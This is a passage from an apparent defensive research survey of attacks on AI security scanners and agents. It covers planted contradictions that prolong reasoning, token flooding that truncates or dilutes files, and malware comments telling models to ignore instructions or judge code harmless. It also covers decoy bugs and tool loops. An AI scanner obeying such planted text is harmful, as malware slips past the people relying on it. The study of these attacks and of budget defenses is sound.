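*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and give the model the passages that best match a question. The attacker adds one passage to the collection. It contains several plausible claims about the answer and a rule about how many of them are true, but its evidence for the claims doesn't fit the rule. The model tries to reconcile the evidence with the rule and can't. As in OverThink, the attacker can query the system but can't see inside it or change the user's question.

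Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 400 questions that require combining facts from several sources. With a contradictory passage in the documents, the models used between 5.3 times (GPT-5.1, from 970 to 5,164) and 24.7 times (Qwen-Plus, from 2,252 to 55,665) as many reasoning tokens as with clean documents. Most of the increase came from the contradiction, and rewriting the passage in different styles added less.

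Accuracy rose under attack, for example from 50% to 75% for DeepSeek-R1 on one set of questions. The extra reasoning may not explain this gain, because one of the claims in the planted passage contains the reference answer, which the models might otherwise have lacked. The experiment shows that a model can reach the right answer despite the contradiction, but not what would happen if the passage contained only wrong answers.

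### Why loops sustain themselves

Models sometimes stop making progress and repeat the same text until they reach the output cap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (September 2026) by looking at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They distinguish persistent looping, where the model repeats identical content, from excessive reflection, where it keeps reconsidering the same issues in different words.

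According to one account, a loop looks much like normal writing at first, but as it develops, the model's attention moves towards the text it has just written. This would explain why loops are so hard to leave. The recent text is repetitive, so giving it more weight makes the next token more likely to continue the repetition, while the task in the prompt has less influence.

The model's attention changes before its output starts to repeat. In one attack designed to cause loops, repetition started after an average of 2,141 tokens, but a classifier based on attention detected a problem with 70% confidence after about 1,270.

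Zhang and colleagues tested whether attention helps to cause loops by adjusting it during generation to resemble the pattern in normal responses. The share of attack inputs that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2% on average across five open models, with no overall loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Attention therefore seems to be part of the cause. Almost three-quarters of the looping remained, so either attention isn't the whole cause or the adjustment was too weak.

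Their account of excessive reflection is harder to assess. They say that the model stays strongly focused on the prompt, but their text defines the measure of focus as attention to the prompt, while their formula adds up attention to the model's own output. Excessive reflection is probably the more important case for security scanners because it is harder to detect than plain repetition. Simple repetition checks also have limits, and one that Li and colleagues tried against ThinkTrap only delayed the server's collapse.

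### Would these inputs slow down a scanner?

None of the attack experiments above involved an AI security scanner. The models were answering questions, solving puzzles or writing software. A scanner is instructed to assess a file, not to follow instructions in it, so it could report an irrelevant planning problem in the file without solving it.

Some results suggest that a puzzle that prolongs a model's reasoning when a user asks for the solution may add very little when the model has another task. In an unsuccessful version of OverThink, the model wrote that a calculation was out of place in a murder mystery, set it aside and solved the mystery. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb against o1 in their own question-answering setup, reasoning rose only from about 920 tokens to 1,100, while OverThink raised it to 13,500.

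Where the text appears may matter too. Claude Code's reasoning increased 2.8 times when the planted problem was in a skill, which the agent is supposed to follow, but only 1.1 times when it was in code. Codex's reasoning increased by almost the same amount in both cases (4.3 and 4.0 times). These agents were using the skills to do a job, whereas a scanner like ClawHub's would read the same skill to decide whether it was safe, and might react quite differently.

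A scanner's instructions may not protect it, because assessing a file can require much of the same work as obeying it. For example, the scanner may have to decode an obscured string to find out what it does. An attacker can therefore build a problem that takes a lot of reasoning into what the scanner has to assess, so the scanner can't skip it.

Contradictions may or may not prolong a scanner's reasoning. A scanner often has to weigh conflicting evidence, such as documentation that describes one behavior and code that does another, but it can simply treat the conflict as suspicious and stop. Missing information may be a bigger problem. Datadog's scanner reads the changed lines of a program, and Nextron's reads short extracts, so both routinely work without the full context. It is an open question whether missing context prolongs a scanner's reasoning as much as a missing premise prolongs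 a model's reasoning about a mathematics problem.

Question-answering systems can also discard text that has nothing to do with the question. When Kumar and colleagues had another model do this, reasoning returned to normal levels for one version of OverThink but not for another. A scanner can't safely do the same, because malware authors would put their code in whatever it discarded. Kumar and colleagues also tried three prompt injection filters, and none flagged the attack.

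Safety checkers are models that judge whether text or an action is safe. In experiments, six earlier attacks barely lengthened a checker's reasoning, but text tailored to the checker's task made it many times longer.

Even if an attack adds as many tokens to a scan as it did in these experiments, the amplification ratio will often be lower, because scanners that reason already use many reasoning tokens without an attack. For example, scanning the 10 kB script with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.156, including 3,000 reasoning tokens. Another 7,000 tokens, roughly what OverThink added for o1, would raise the cost to $0.44, or 2.8 times as much. The 53,000 tokens that CODE added for Qwen-Plus would raise it to about $2.28, or 15 times as much.

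Developers have since released newer models than most of those in these tests. OpenAI has followed o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has followed Claude 3.7 and 4.5 with Fable 5.2. Google also has newer models than Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Operators don't always switch immediately, so results for older models can still apply to scanners in use. For example, VirusTotal's skill scanner was using Gemini 3 Flash in February 2026.

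The limited evidence on newer models doesn't suggest that the problem is going away. With the same OverThink attack on FreshQA, Kumar and colleagues measured 2,180 reasoning tokens for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5, although both normally used about 560. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 under attack, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. Newer models might be better at recognizing irrelevant problems, but they might also be more likely to work through difficult ones. These experiments don't show which effect is larger for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, or whether prompts tuned to older models still work on them.

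## Files padded to overload the scanner's context window

Token flooding means padding a file with text so that it fills the scanner's context window or costs more to read. Padding increases how much the model reads, unlike a planted puzzle, which makes it write more. Padding takes no skill, and the attacker can put it in comments or unused code.

Padding a file raises the cost of reading it, which can amount to denial of wallet. It can also make the scanner miss malware. If the padded file no longer fits in the context window, the scanner has to leave part of it out (truncation), and the malicious code may be in that part. Even if everything fits, the model may overlook a few malicious lines among tens of thousands of harmless ones (dilution). Missed malware is more useful to most attackers than a higher scanning cost.

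### The cost of reading a padded file

At four bytes per token, a 3 MB file is 750,000 tokens, 300 times as many as a 10 kB script. Reading it with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $6.00 at the November 2026 list price. If the model then writes 3,300 tokens of reasoning and answer, the same as for the script, the scan costs $6.14 in total. The same scan costs $1.53 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Both figures are about 39 times the cost of scanning the 10 kB script. The factor is 39 rather than 300 because output makes up most of the small script's cost, and padding doesn't necessarily increase output. The amplification ratio is still about 1, but an operator who accepts files of this size from anyone could still face a large bill. Scanning a thousand of them a day would cost about $6,100 a day on Fable 5.2.

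Padding probably delays a scanner less than prolonged reasoning does, since models process input in parallel. Still, a 750,000-token input may well take noticeably longer than the inputs Wyss and colleagues timed, which averaged about 25,000 tokens.

If a file doesn't fit in the context window, the scanner can split it into chunks and send each one to the model in a separate call. The chunks should overlap, so that a split doesn't cut a suspicious function in half. For a file of F tokens, chunks of C tokens and an overlap of V tokens, the number of calls k is

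k = (F − V) / (C − V), rounded up

Each call repeats the scanner's instructions (I tokens) and produces its own reasoning and answer (O tokens), so the totals are

input tokens = F + (k − 1)V + kI

output tokens = kO

With 500 tokens of instructions and 3,300 tokens of output per call, the 3 MB file costs the following on Fable 5.2:

| How the scanner reads the file | Calls | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
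|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | $6.00 | $0.13 | $6.14 |
| Chunks of 50,000 tokens, overlapping by 5,000 | 17 | $6.71 | $2.24 | $8.95 |
| Chunks of 10,000 tokens, overlapping by 1,000 | 84 | $7.00 | $11.09 | $18.09 |

Smaller chunks cost more mainly because the model reasons about each one separately. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a model might write very little about a chunk of obvious filler. But an attacker could plant a side problem in every chunk. If each problem added 7,000 reasoning tokens, as the problems in OverThink did for o1, the 17-call scan would cost another $4.76.

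Splitting the file into chunks can also save money by keeping each prompt below the 100,000 tokens at which Claude Haiku 5.5's higher rate begins. At that model's prices, the 17-call scan costs about 11 cents, while sending the file as a single prompt would cost about 38 cents, not counting output.

The main drawback of splitting a file into chunks is that the model never analyzes the whole program at once. One chunk might collect passwords and another might send data to a server, and either could look ordinary by itself. Wyss and colleagues got malicious code past their models by spreading it across a large update, and splitting the code into chunks should make that easier.

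### Truncation and dilution

Truncating a file takes less compute than reading all of it, but the scanner has to drop text before the model has read it. If it keeps only the beginning of the file, the attacker can put the filler first and the malicious code last. Keeping the beginning and the end leaves the middle unread. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can try a few layouts, or put filler on both sides of the malicious code. Some model services return an error instead of truncating when the input is too long, and the scan then ends without a verdict.

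Dilution is harder to pin down, because the malicious code is there for the model to read. One plausible cause is the way attention works. The model gives the earlier tokens scores and converts these into weights that add up to 1. In a simplified case, one important token has the score s and n filler tokens all have the score 0. The weight on the important token is then

weight = e^s / (e^s + n)

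With s = 8, the important token gets 54% of the weight among 2,500 filler tokens, but only 0.4% among 750,000. To get back to 54%, its score would have to rise by about 5.7, the natural logarithm of 300. Real models combine many of these calculations and can learn to give important tokens very high scores, so the formula doesn't predict how often a model will miss something. But it shows how extra text could matter even if none of it is misleading.

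### Cloudflare's test on 100 malicious scripts

Cloudflare (2026) tested how well language models detect malicious code in files of very different sizes, although it set out to study whether notices in a script can persuade AI code reviewers that the code is legitimate. The question arose in March 2026, when its threat intelligence team, Cloudforce One, was looking into scripts that customers were using to tunnel VPN traffic through Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. One script contained thousands of lines of such notices, repeated in several languages.

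In a first test on 2,000-token snippets, the notices mostly made models more suspicious. The researchers then took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for proxies or tunneling, and the rest hosted files or abused streaming services. The researchers made 23 variants of each script, with up to 1,000 notices inserted at random points between statements, and asked seven models whether each variant was malicious. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but calls three "frontier" and four "non-frontier", meaning faster and cheaper.

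The experiment took 18,400 calls. Seven models would account for only 16,100, so the researchers apparently ran one model twice or left an eighth model out of their tables.

File size made far more difference than the notices did:

| File size | Scripts | Detected, no notices | Detected, 1 notice | Detected, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 kB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
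| 500 kB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

The models detected at least 94% of the original scripts below 500 kB, but only 17.6% of those above 3 MB. The two middle groups contain only 13 scripts in total, so it's unclear where detection starts to fall or how steeply. According to Cloudflare, the large files typically contained whole software libraries, such as React, which developers use to build web pages, or a toolkit for the TON blockchain. The malicious part might be a few lines that send stolen data to an account on the messaging service Telegram.

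Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the notices took up:

| Share of file made up of notices | Valid answers | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that the notices work best in a "bypass zone", where they make up less than 1% of a file. But file size could explain much of this pattern. Twenty notices make up a far smaller share of a 3 MB file than of a 10 kB one. The under-1% group therefore contains more large files, which the models usually missed even without notices, and the groups above 25% contain more small files, which they usually caught. Without notices, the models detected about 91% of the scripts up to 3 MB. If scripts over 3 MB made up about half of the under-1% group, rather than a third as in the whole collection,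 size alone would lower detection in that group to roughly 53%.

The comparison within each size group is more informative because it holds size roughly constant. Within groups, adding 20 notices changed detection by −7 to +5 percentage points, and the largest drop was in the group with only three scripts.

"Non-frontier model 1" did seem easy to mislead. It detected 90% of the original scripts but only 67% after the researchers added 20 notices. For the other six models, the change in detection rate ranged from a 5-point fall to a 10-point rise.

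With 1,000 notices claiming innocence, five of the seven models detected more malicious scripts than with none, and one model's detection rate rose from 65% to 91%. The language of the notices mattered for some models, and Russian notices raised one model's detection rate to 82%, compared with 68% for English ones. Filling a file with such repetitive claims is therefore a poor way to hide malware from most of these models. Library code may be much better padding because it looks ordinary and much of the internet's legitimate software contains it.

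### What the low detection rate measures

The fall to 17.6% could come from truncation, dilution or some other difference between large and small scripts. The models' context windows ranged from 376 kB to 2.8 MB, so none could read a whole file larger than 3 MB. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to make them fit. These were presumably the 46 scripts larger than 500 kB, which all exceeded the smallest window, and one slightly smaller script.

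In every size group where detection was low, at least one model read shortened files. The high detection rates below 500 kB come almost entirely from files that all the models could read in full. Cloudflare doesn't report how often the malicious lines survived the shortening. When a model called a shortened file harmless, it may have missed the malicious code, or it may have reasonably judged the harmless code that was left.

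Cloudflare argues, plausibly, that dilution was part of the problem, because even the models with the largest context windows failed to find malicious code among library code. But non-frontier model 1, which had the smallest window, had the highest detection rate on the original scripts, at 90%. Only 67 of the 100 scripts were 3 MB or smaller, so it must have flagged roughly 23 or more of the 33 largest, after reading at most about an eighth of each. The model with the largest window detected 62% overall.

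Perhaps the shortened files contained less harmless code to distract non-frontier model 1, or the model may just call more files malicious, including harmless ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every script in it was malicious or abusive, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The large scripts were also different programs from the small ones, not padded versions of them. They were possibly written for different purposes, and their malicious parts may have been harder to recognize at any length. A cleaner experiment would take small scripts that the models reliably detect and add library code in steps. If detection fell while the file still fitted in the context window, the fall would be due to dilution. A further fall once the file exceeded the window would suggest truncation. The Cloudflare team added only notices, not library code.

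A scanner that misses four out of five large malicious files has a serious problem, whatever the cause, but it is a different problem from denial of service. When Cloudflare writes that large files "exhaust" the context window, it means that they fill it. The experiment measured verdicts, not tokens, time or money, and a wrong verdict does not in itself mean that the scan used more resources.

Cloudflare's experiment came closest to denial of service in what the company calls "format breakdown". With 1,000 or more notices, some frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict in the fixed format the scanner's software expected. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its figures on the share of notices, so they count as neither detections nor misses, and it does not report how often they occurred.

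### An npm package that floods the context window

In June 2026, Socket, a company that checks open-source packages for malware, described a real package that seems to have been written to overload AI scanners (*npm Package Uses Prompt Injection and Token Flooding to Disrupt AI Malware Scanners*, 2026). According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts, the package's huge main file combined repetitive comments to flood the context window, fake instructions to override the scanner's own, text meant to provoke a refusal, and obfuscated code.

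The antivirus company ESET describes what is probably the same package, without naming it. The package's main file repeated "You're absolutely right!", a chatbot cliché, tens of thousands of times before a malicious script. ESET thinks the author hoped to exhaust the context window so that a model couldn't practically analyze the script.

The phrase is 24 characters long, or about six tokens at four bytes per token. Repeating it 50,000 times would produce 1.2 MB of text, or about 300,000 tokens, which would overflow a 128,000-token window but fill less than a third of a million-token one. Reading it would cost about $2.40 on Fable 5.2 and $0.60 on Sonnet 5.5. These figures are rough because "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and a model may split a repeated phrase into fewer tokens than usual.

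The layout suggests that the author mainly wanted the scanner to cut the file off before reaching the malicious code. Padding has to come before the code to hide it from a scanner that reads only the beginning of a file, but it could go anywhere if the aim were just to run up a bill. The author may not have had a serious aim at all. According to Plushcap, Socket thought the package might be closer to protest or trolling than to an ordinary malware campaign, and the choice of phrase fits that view. The padding is also very crude, since ordinary software can find 50,000 copies of the same phrase and remove them before the model reads anything.

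Neither Plushcap's summary nor ESET's description includes measurements of the package's effect on a scanner. The package is good evidence that somebody tried token flooding outside a laboratory, but not that the attempt worked.

### Malware addressed to AI scanners

Other malware authors write text for AI scanners, but usually much less of it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports 84 distinct samples that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. They belong to four malware families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The search used CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that uses or targets AI, which Fetterman had presented the month before in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026).

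FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment telling language models that the file needs no analysis because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Talos found exactly the same comment in nine other scripts, from at least four actors.

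This is nearly the opposite of token flooding, because the comment adds only a few dozen tokens and probably shortens the scan if it misleads a model. The security company Koi found a similar case in an npm package that imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. The package contained an unused line of text with an instruction for the model to forget what it knew and accept that the code was legitimate. The package had almost 17,000 downloads, but Koi doesn't know whether the line ever fooled a scanner.

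In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. That rate is high enough to make two lines of text worth adding, since doing so takes the attacker almost no effort. The figure covers only the best techniques, not all 84 samples, and it measures what the models concluded, not how many tokens they used. Fetterman adds that the text has to be readable to influence a model, so defenders can always search for it.

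The 84 samples are weak evidence of how common token flooding is. Fetterman's category covers malware containing written instructions meant to influence automated analysis, so it would exclude a file padded only with ordinary library code, no matter how much computation the file took to scan. FRUITSHELL clearly isn't an attempt to exhaust a scanner, and being in the same category doesn't make the other three families attempts either.

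Some attackers want to stop the scan rather than prolong it. ESET found a script, used against a target in Ukraine, that contained a comment designed to make the model refuse to continue. The worm sample that Cohen described used the same idea.

### Evidence of deliberate exhaustion

In a laboratory, it is easy to make a program more expensive for an AI model to analyze. For Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 to recover a password hidden in a small compiled program. They then repeated the task with versions that behaved identically but that an obfuscation tool had made harder to read. The plain version cost $0.43 to analyze and took just under two minutes. Several of the obfuscated ones cost about $6 each, or 14 times as much, and a supervising model stopped those attempts before Claude found the password. Across the 20 versions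 with usable results, successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83.

Stronger settings could raise the cost further without changing the program's behavior. For one combination of two obfuscation methods, switching from the default settings to the most aggressive ones raised the cost from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 minutes to 35. The model solved the task both times.

There is little evidence of deliberate exhaustion outside the laboratory. The npm package is the one clear attempt among these cases, and its author may have been joking. The notices that Cloudflare found ran to thousands of lines, so they were also a kind of padding, but their content shows that the author wanted to persuade the model. They probably didn't cost much to scan either. Three thousand lines of 80 characters come to about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 48 cents to read on Fable 5.2. Cloudflare's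 large scripts may not have been padded deliberately, since developers routinely bundle whole libraries into their programs. None of these reports describes a slowed scanner, a backed-up queue or an unexpectedly high bill.

There could be more attempts than these reports describe. Researchers can find text addressed to AI scanners by searching for it, but a file that is merely expensive to analyze is harder to spot. Malware authors obfuscated their code long before AI scanners existed, so even a file that costs 14 times the usual amount to scan is weak evidence that its author meant to attack the scanner. An operator would be more likely to notice a deliberate attack in its own usage records, for example if one account kept uploading harmless files that were unusually expensive to scan.

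## Loops in scanners that call tools

The scans described so far call the model once, or once for each chunk of a file. A scanning agent instead chooses and calls tools over several turns before it gives a verdict. The model decides after each turn whether to continue, so a file can influence both the number of calls and the compute each one uses.

### The cycle and its cost

At the start of a turn, the model reads the operator's instructions, the file or a description of it, and the history of the scan. It then requests a tool, for example to unpack an archive, search the code or run a program in a sandbox. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the request and the result to the history. The model reads the longer history and either requests another tool or writes its verdict.

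Models don't remember earlier calls, so each call has to include the history again. If the first turn reads c tokens and every turn adds g tokens, turn number i reads c + (i − 1)g tokens. Over n turns, this adds up to

tokens read = nc + gn(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the second grows roughly with its square. With c = 20,000 and g = 3,000, the second term is larger from the fifteenth turn on. The table shows the cost of this reading at Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens:

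| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost if cached text is 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| 10 | 335,000 | $2.68 | $0.61 |
| 50 | 4,675,000 | $37.40 | $4.94 |
| 100 | 16,850,000 | $134.80 | $15.76 |

Without caching, a scan with ten times as many turns costs 50 times as much. Output makes up a smaller share of the cost than it does in a single call. If the model writes 500 of the 3,000 tokens added each turn, its output over a hundred turns costs only $2. The history would fill Fable 5.2's million-token window after about 325 turns, and by then the scan would have cost about $1,300.

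Prompt caching makes re-reading cheaper because most of the history is identical to what the model processed one turn earlier. The table assumes a 90% discount, but a discount of any size lowers the price of old text without changing how often the model reads it. Even with the 90% discount, a hundred turns cost 26 times as much as ten.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for agents in general and show the effect in a small experiment. They added 400 tokens of padding to the results of a document search tool. Padding only the first result added about 405 tokens to the input of each of the next three calls, while padding every result added 404, then 812, then 1,214. In another experiment, only 14% to 43% of the input came from the cache, so caching can save much less than the table shows.

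An early tool result costs more than a late one because the model reads it on every later turn. In a hundred-turn scan, the model reads a 30,000-token result from the first turn 99 times, which costs about $24 without caching. The same result costs 24 cents if it arrives just before the last turn. Token flooding is therefore more effective against a scanning agent than against a scanner that reads each file once.

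### Repetition, variation and useful work

A scan may take a long time because the agent is stuck or because the file requires a long analysis. A stuck agent may keep making the same request and getting the same result, or it may take different steps that bring it no closer to a verdict.

In their survey of resource consumption attacks, Zhang and colleagues classify excessive output by whether it still serves the task and whether it is still progressing towards an end. The first criterion doesn't help much with a scanner, because unpacking one more layer of a suspicious file always serves the task, even if there is nothing inside.

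An attacker can build an archive that contains an exact copy of itself, but a scanner can detect this by comparing fingerprints. If the attacker puts a different filler file in each layer, the fingerprints no longer match. A scanner unpacking 100 such layers can't tell whether the work is justified until it reaches the last one, which might contain malware or nothing.

The scanner can still reduce the cost per layer by using an ordinary program to unpack all the layers in a single turn, within the usual limits on time and disk space. If the agent instead requests a separate tool call for each layer, 100 layers could cost as much as the hundred-turn scan in the table.

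Layered obfuscation is similar. A script decodes text into a second script, which decodes a third, and so on. File size sometimes limits the number of layers. Base64, a common way of writing data as text, makes the data a third longer each time, so a 10 kB file can hold at most about 16 layers around a 100-byte command, since 100 × (4/3)^16 is about 10,000. Each decoded layer is shorter than the one before, so the process has to end, and software can compare the lengths without understanding the code.

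However, a script can calculate the next layer instead of storing it. A few lines of code can then keep generating different scripts of the same length, so the length no longer shows how many are left.

### Decoy bugs

An agent looking for vulnerabilities can also waste time on bugs planted for that purpose. In *Chaff Bugs*, Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) proposed this as a defense. They added thousands of harmless bugs to programs such as the web server nginx so that attackers would waste effort trying to exploit them.

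The bugs let an attacker write past the end of a memory buffer, which is often enough to take over a program. Some of the writes only reach a variable that has no effect on the program. In other bugs, checks scattered through the code restrict the written value so that it can at worst cause a crash. To rule out a bug of the second kind, an attacker has to consider every path that leads to it, because one of them might skip a check.

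A popular crash-sorting tool rated all 2,864 planted bugs it was given as "exploitable" or "probably exploitable". Such tools err on the side of caution to avoid missing real bugs, and a security scanner would too. But Hu and colleagues didn't try to make their bugs look natural, so an attacker who recognized the patterns could have skipped them. They also didn't test the bugs on AI agents.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on AI agents that search source code for vulnerabilities. These agents do much of the same work as a scanning agent, but here the agent works for the attacker and the code's owner is the defender.

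In 300 runs with one model, checking a suspected vulnerability took 11 times as long as coming up with it. The agent suspected an average of 32 vulnerabilities per run, started checking 24 and gave up on 63% of those checks. A decoy that the agent checks therefore takes time away from checking real vulnerabilities.

The RedHerring system copies the structure of a published vulnerability but puts an impossible condition in front of the dangerous operation. In a toy example, the code continues only if the square of an input number leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 77. No whole number meets this condition. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can confirm this quickly, because squares leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and this one would have to leave 6. Someone who doesn't know the factors could still try all 77 possible remainders. RedHerring uses numbers so large that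 neither trying every remainder nor finding the factors is practical.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 33 open-source projects. With the same budget, the agents found 39% to 60% fewer real vulnerabilities when the code contained decoys, and they spent 31% to 52% of their output tokens on the decoys. An agent warned about decoys still found 37% fewer vulnerabilities in code that contained them than an agent given the same warning found in code without them. Because the budget was fixed, the decoys made the agents miss vulnerabilities rather than spend more money.

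A malicious author could try the same thing on a scanning agent by hiding a real backdoor among decoys. This might work less well, because a scanner can raise an alarm without proving that a bug is exploitable. But a scanner that flagged every dangerous-looking path would also flag a lot of ordinary software.

### Attacks through an agent's tools

The largest reported increases come from experiments in which the attacker controls a tool or its results. These experiments used general-purpose agents, not security scanners.

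In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified the servers that run an agent's tools. A modified server withheld its result until the agent had made a series of calls, writing out a long sequence in each one. If the agent shortened the sequence, the server required it again. The result was correct, so the agent could still finish its task.

The tests covered six models and 464 simple queries, using an emulator whose tools returned prepared results. The biggest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average output on one set of queries rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase was 66-fold. These figures count only output tokens, so they don't measure the total cost. Under attack, 76% to 96% of queries led to both a prolonged exchange and a correct answer, depending on the model and the set of queries. Without the attack, the agents answered 84% to 100%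 of queries correctly.

The ratios are so high largely because the original tasks were tiny. Under attack, the models averaged 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens per query. If an ordinary ten-turn scan already produces 5,000 output tokens, another 60,000 would make the output 13 times as long, which is still a serious increase but far below 658 times. In the experiment, the attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same hardware.

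In *Persistent Billable State*, the attacker usually controls only what a tool returns. For example, a document service might return a padded page and prompt the agent to request the next one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 sessions, including some without an attack, on six families of models. Their highest figure, 14,293, is the total input of a session divided by the input of its first call. This isn't an amplification ratio, because it is high for any long session. It would be 843 for the hundred-turn scan in the table above, even without an attack.

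The dollar figures are more informative. Among the attack sessions for which Zhang, Xia and colleagues had prices, the average cost was 82 cents and the highest was $3.40. Nine benign sessions averaged 1.4 cents, but they involved a different task. When the researchers compared attacks with benign sessions of the same length, four turns, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one type barely raised it. This suggests that an attacker gains most by keeping the agent running for more turns, which is consistent with the formula.

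They also tested whether shortening the history helps. On tasks where later results repeated the important facts, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarizing older results. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents on two services completed 10 and 11 of 12 tasks when the software summarized those results, but only 2 of 12 on each service when it deleted them.

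Summaries are riskier in a scanner, because an attacker can hide malicious code in whatever the summaries leave out. Shortening the history also removes an accidental safeguard, because a scan that never fills its context window can continue indefinitely.

An attacker normally can't make a scanner's unpacker request extra calls, because the unpacker belongs to the operator. But most of the unpacker's output comes from the attacker's file. The attacker may have even more control if the agent follows web addresses in the file, because the attacker could run the server at one of those addresses and keep returning pages that lead to more pages.

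### Running out of memory or disk space

Tools also use memory and disk space. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a program that looks for ways to exhaust both. It finds places where an agent stores data, then writes and refines requests that make the agent store as much as possible. In tests on 20 open-source agents, again general-purpose ones, the program found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities.

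The best attack depends on how long the agent keeps its data. If it releases everything after each request, a single request has to exhaust the resource. If it keeps data until the end of a session, the attacker can build up usage over several requests. Some data stays even after the session ends. One agent allowed about ten requests per session and stopped downloads after 30 seconds, which limited each file to around 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full.

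A scanning agent could have the same flaw if it kept unpacked files or sandbox logs after each scan. Its token usage might look normal, and the scan that fails might be a legitimate user's. The developers of AutoGPT, one of the agents tested, fixed a similar flaw by limiting downloads to 100 MB each and 1 GB per task directory, and deleting the directory afterwards.

Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if its developers hadn't specified a minimum. A larger server would take longer to fill, but would still fill up if nothing deleted the data.

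### Can a scanner tell when to stop?

Ideally, a scanning agent would stop as soon as further analysis could reveal nothing harmful, but no general test can identify that point. Suppose such a test existed. For any program P, one could write a file that runs P and then deletes the user's documents. Assuming P itself is harmless, the file does harm only if P eventually finishes, so the test would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

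Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory. A real computer could in principle try every possibility, but a small amount of code, such as RedHerring's impossible conditions, can make that impractical. These are worst cases, though, and simpler tests can still work on many files.

Exact repetition is the easiest problem to detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the last three outputs or file states are identical, or whether the same error keeps coming back. This check takes almost no compute, but an attacker can defeat it by changing a single byte each time. It can also raise a false alarm when an agent is waiting for a sandbox to finish.

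Software can also measure progress by counting what is left, such as unopened files or text that still needs decoding. This works if the count can only go down, but fails if each file leads to new ones, as in a long chain of nested archives.

Counting completed steps has a similar weakness, because an attacker could create as many steps as needed in a scan by adding layers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a system that released more money only when ordinary software confirmed that an agent had reached a milestone. Agents completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of 10 cents. But the milestone system allowed up to 16 cents, so the larger budget may explain the difference.

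A history that grows unusually fast is another warning sign. In a replay of 41 recorded attacks, a rule based on growth stopped 40 before any other limit did, and it interrupted 2 of 1,050 benign runs. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also constructed attacks that grew slowly enough to avoid the rule and had to be stopped by other limits. The rule might work less well for scanners, because legitimate tools such as decompilers can return a lot of text at once.

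Asking a model whether the agent is behaving suspiciously seems much less useful. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, neither the agent's own model nor two separate safety models flagged more than 3% of the attacks. The extra calls looked like a normal part of using the tool.

Operators can also check their own code for unlimited loops before deploying it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches agent code for cycles that can keep calling a model or tool without a firm limit. The program reported 74 such cycles in 6,549 open-source agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

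The most common flaw was retrying after an error with no limit. One planning agent kept asking the model for a plan until it got one that the software could parse and accept. A scanner that asks again whenever it can't parse a verdict could get stuck in the same way, and Cloudflare's experiment showed that a file can provoke malformed answers. Many of the loops ended only when the model's output met a condition, such as containing no tool requests. Hou and colleagues don't count this as a firm limit, because whoever writes the input can influence the output.

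Their program finds missing limits, but it can't identify a scan whose steps keep changing without making progress, because that depends on the file and on how the model interprets it. A fixed limit would end such a scan, but also a justified analysis of the same length.

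## Limits on tokens, turns, time and money

No general test can determine when a scanning agent should stop, so operators have to set limits. A scan budget limits the tokens, turns, time or money one scan may use. Operators also need a smaller limit on each model call, and larger limits on each submitter and on the whole service.

### Four levels of budget

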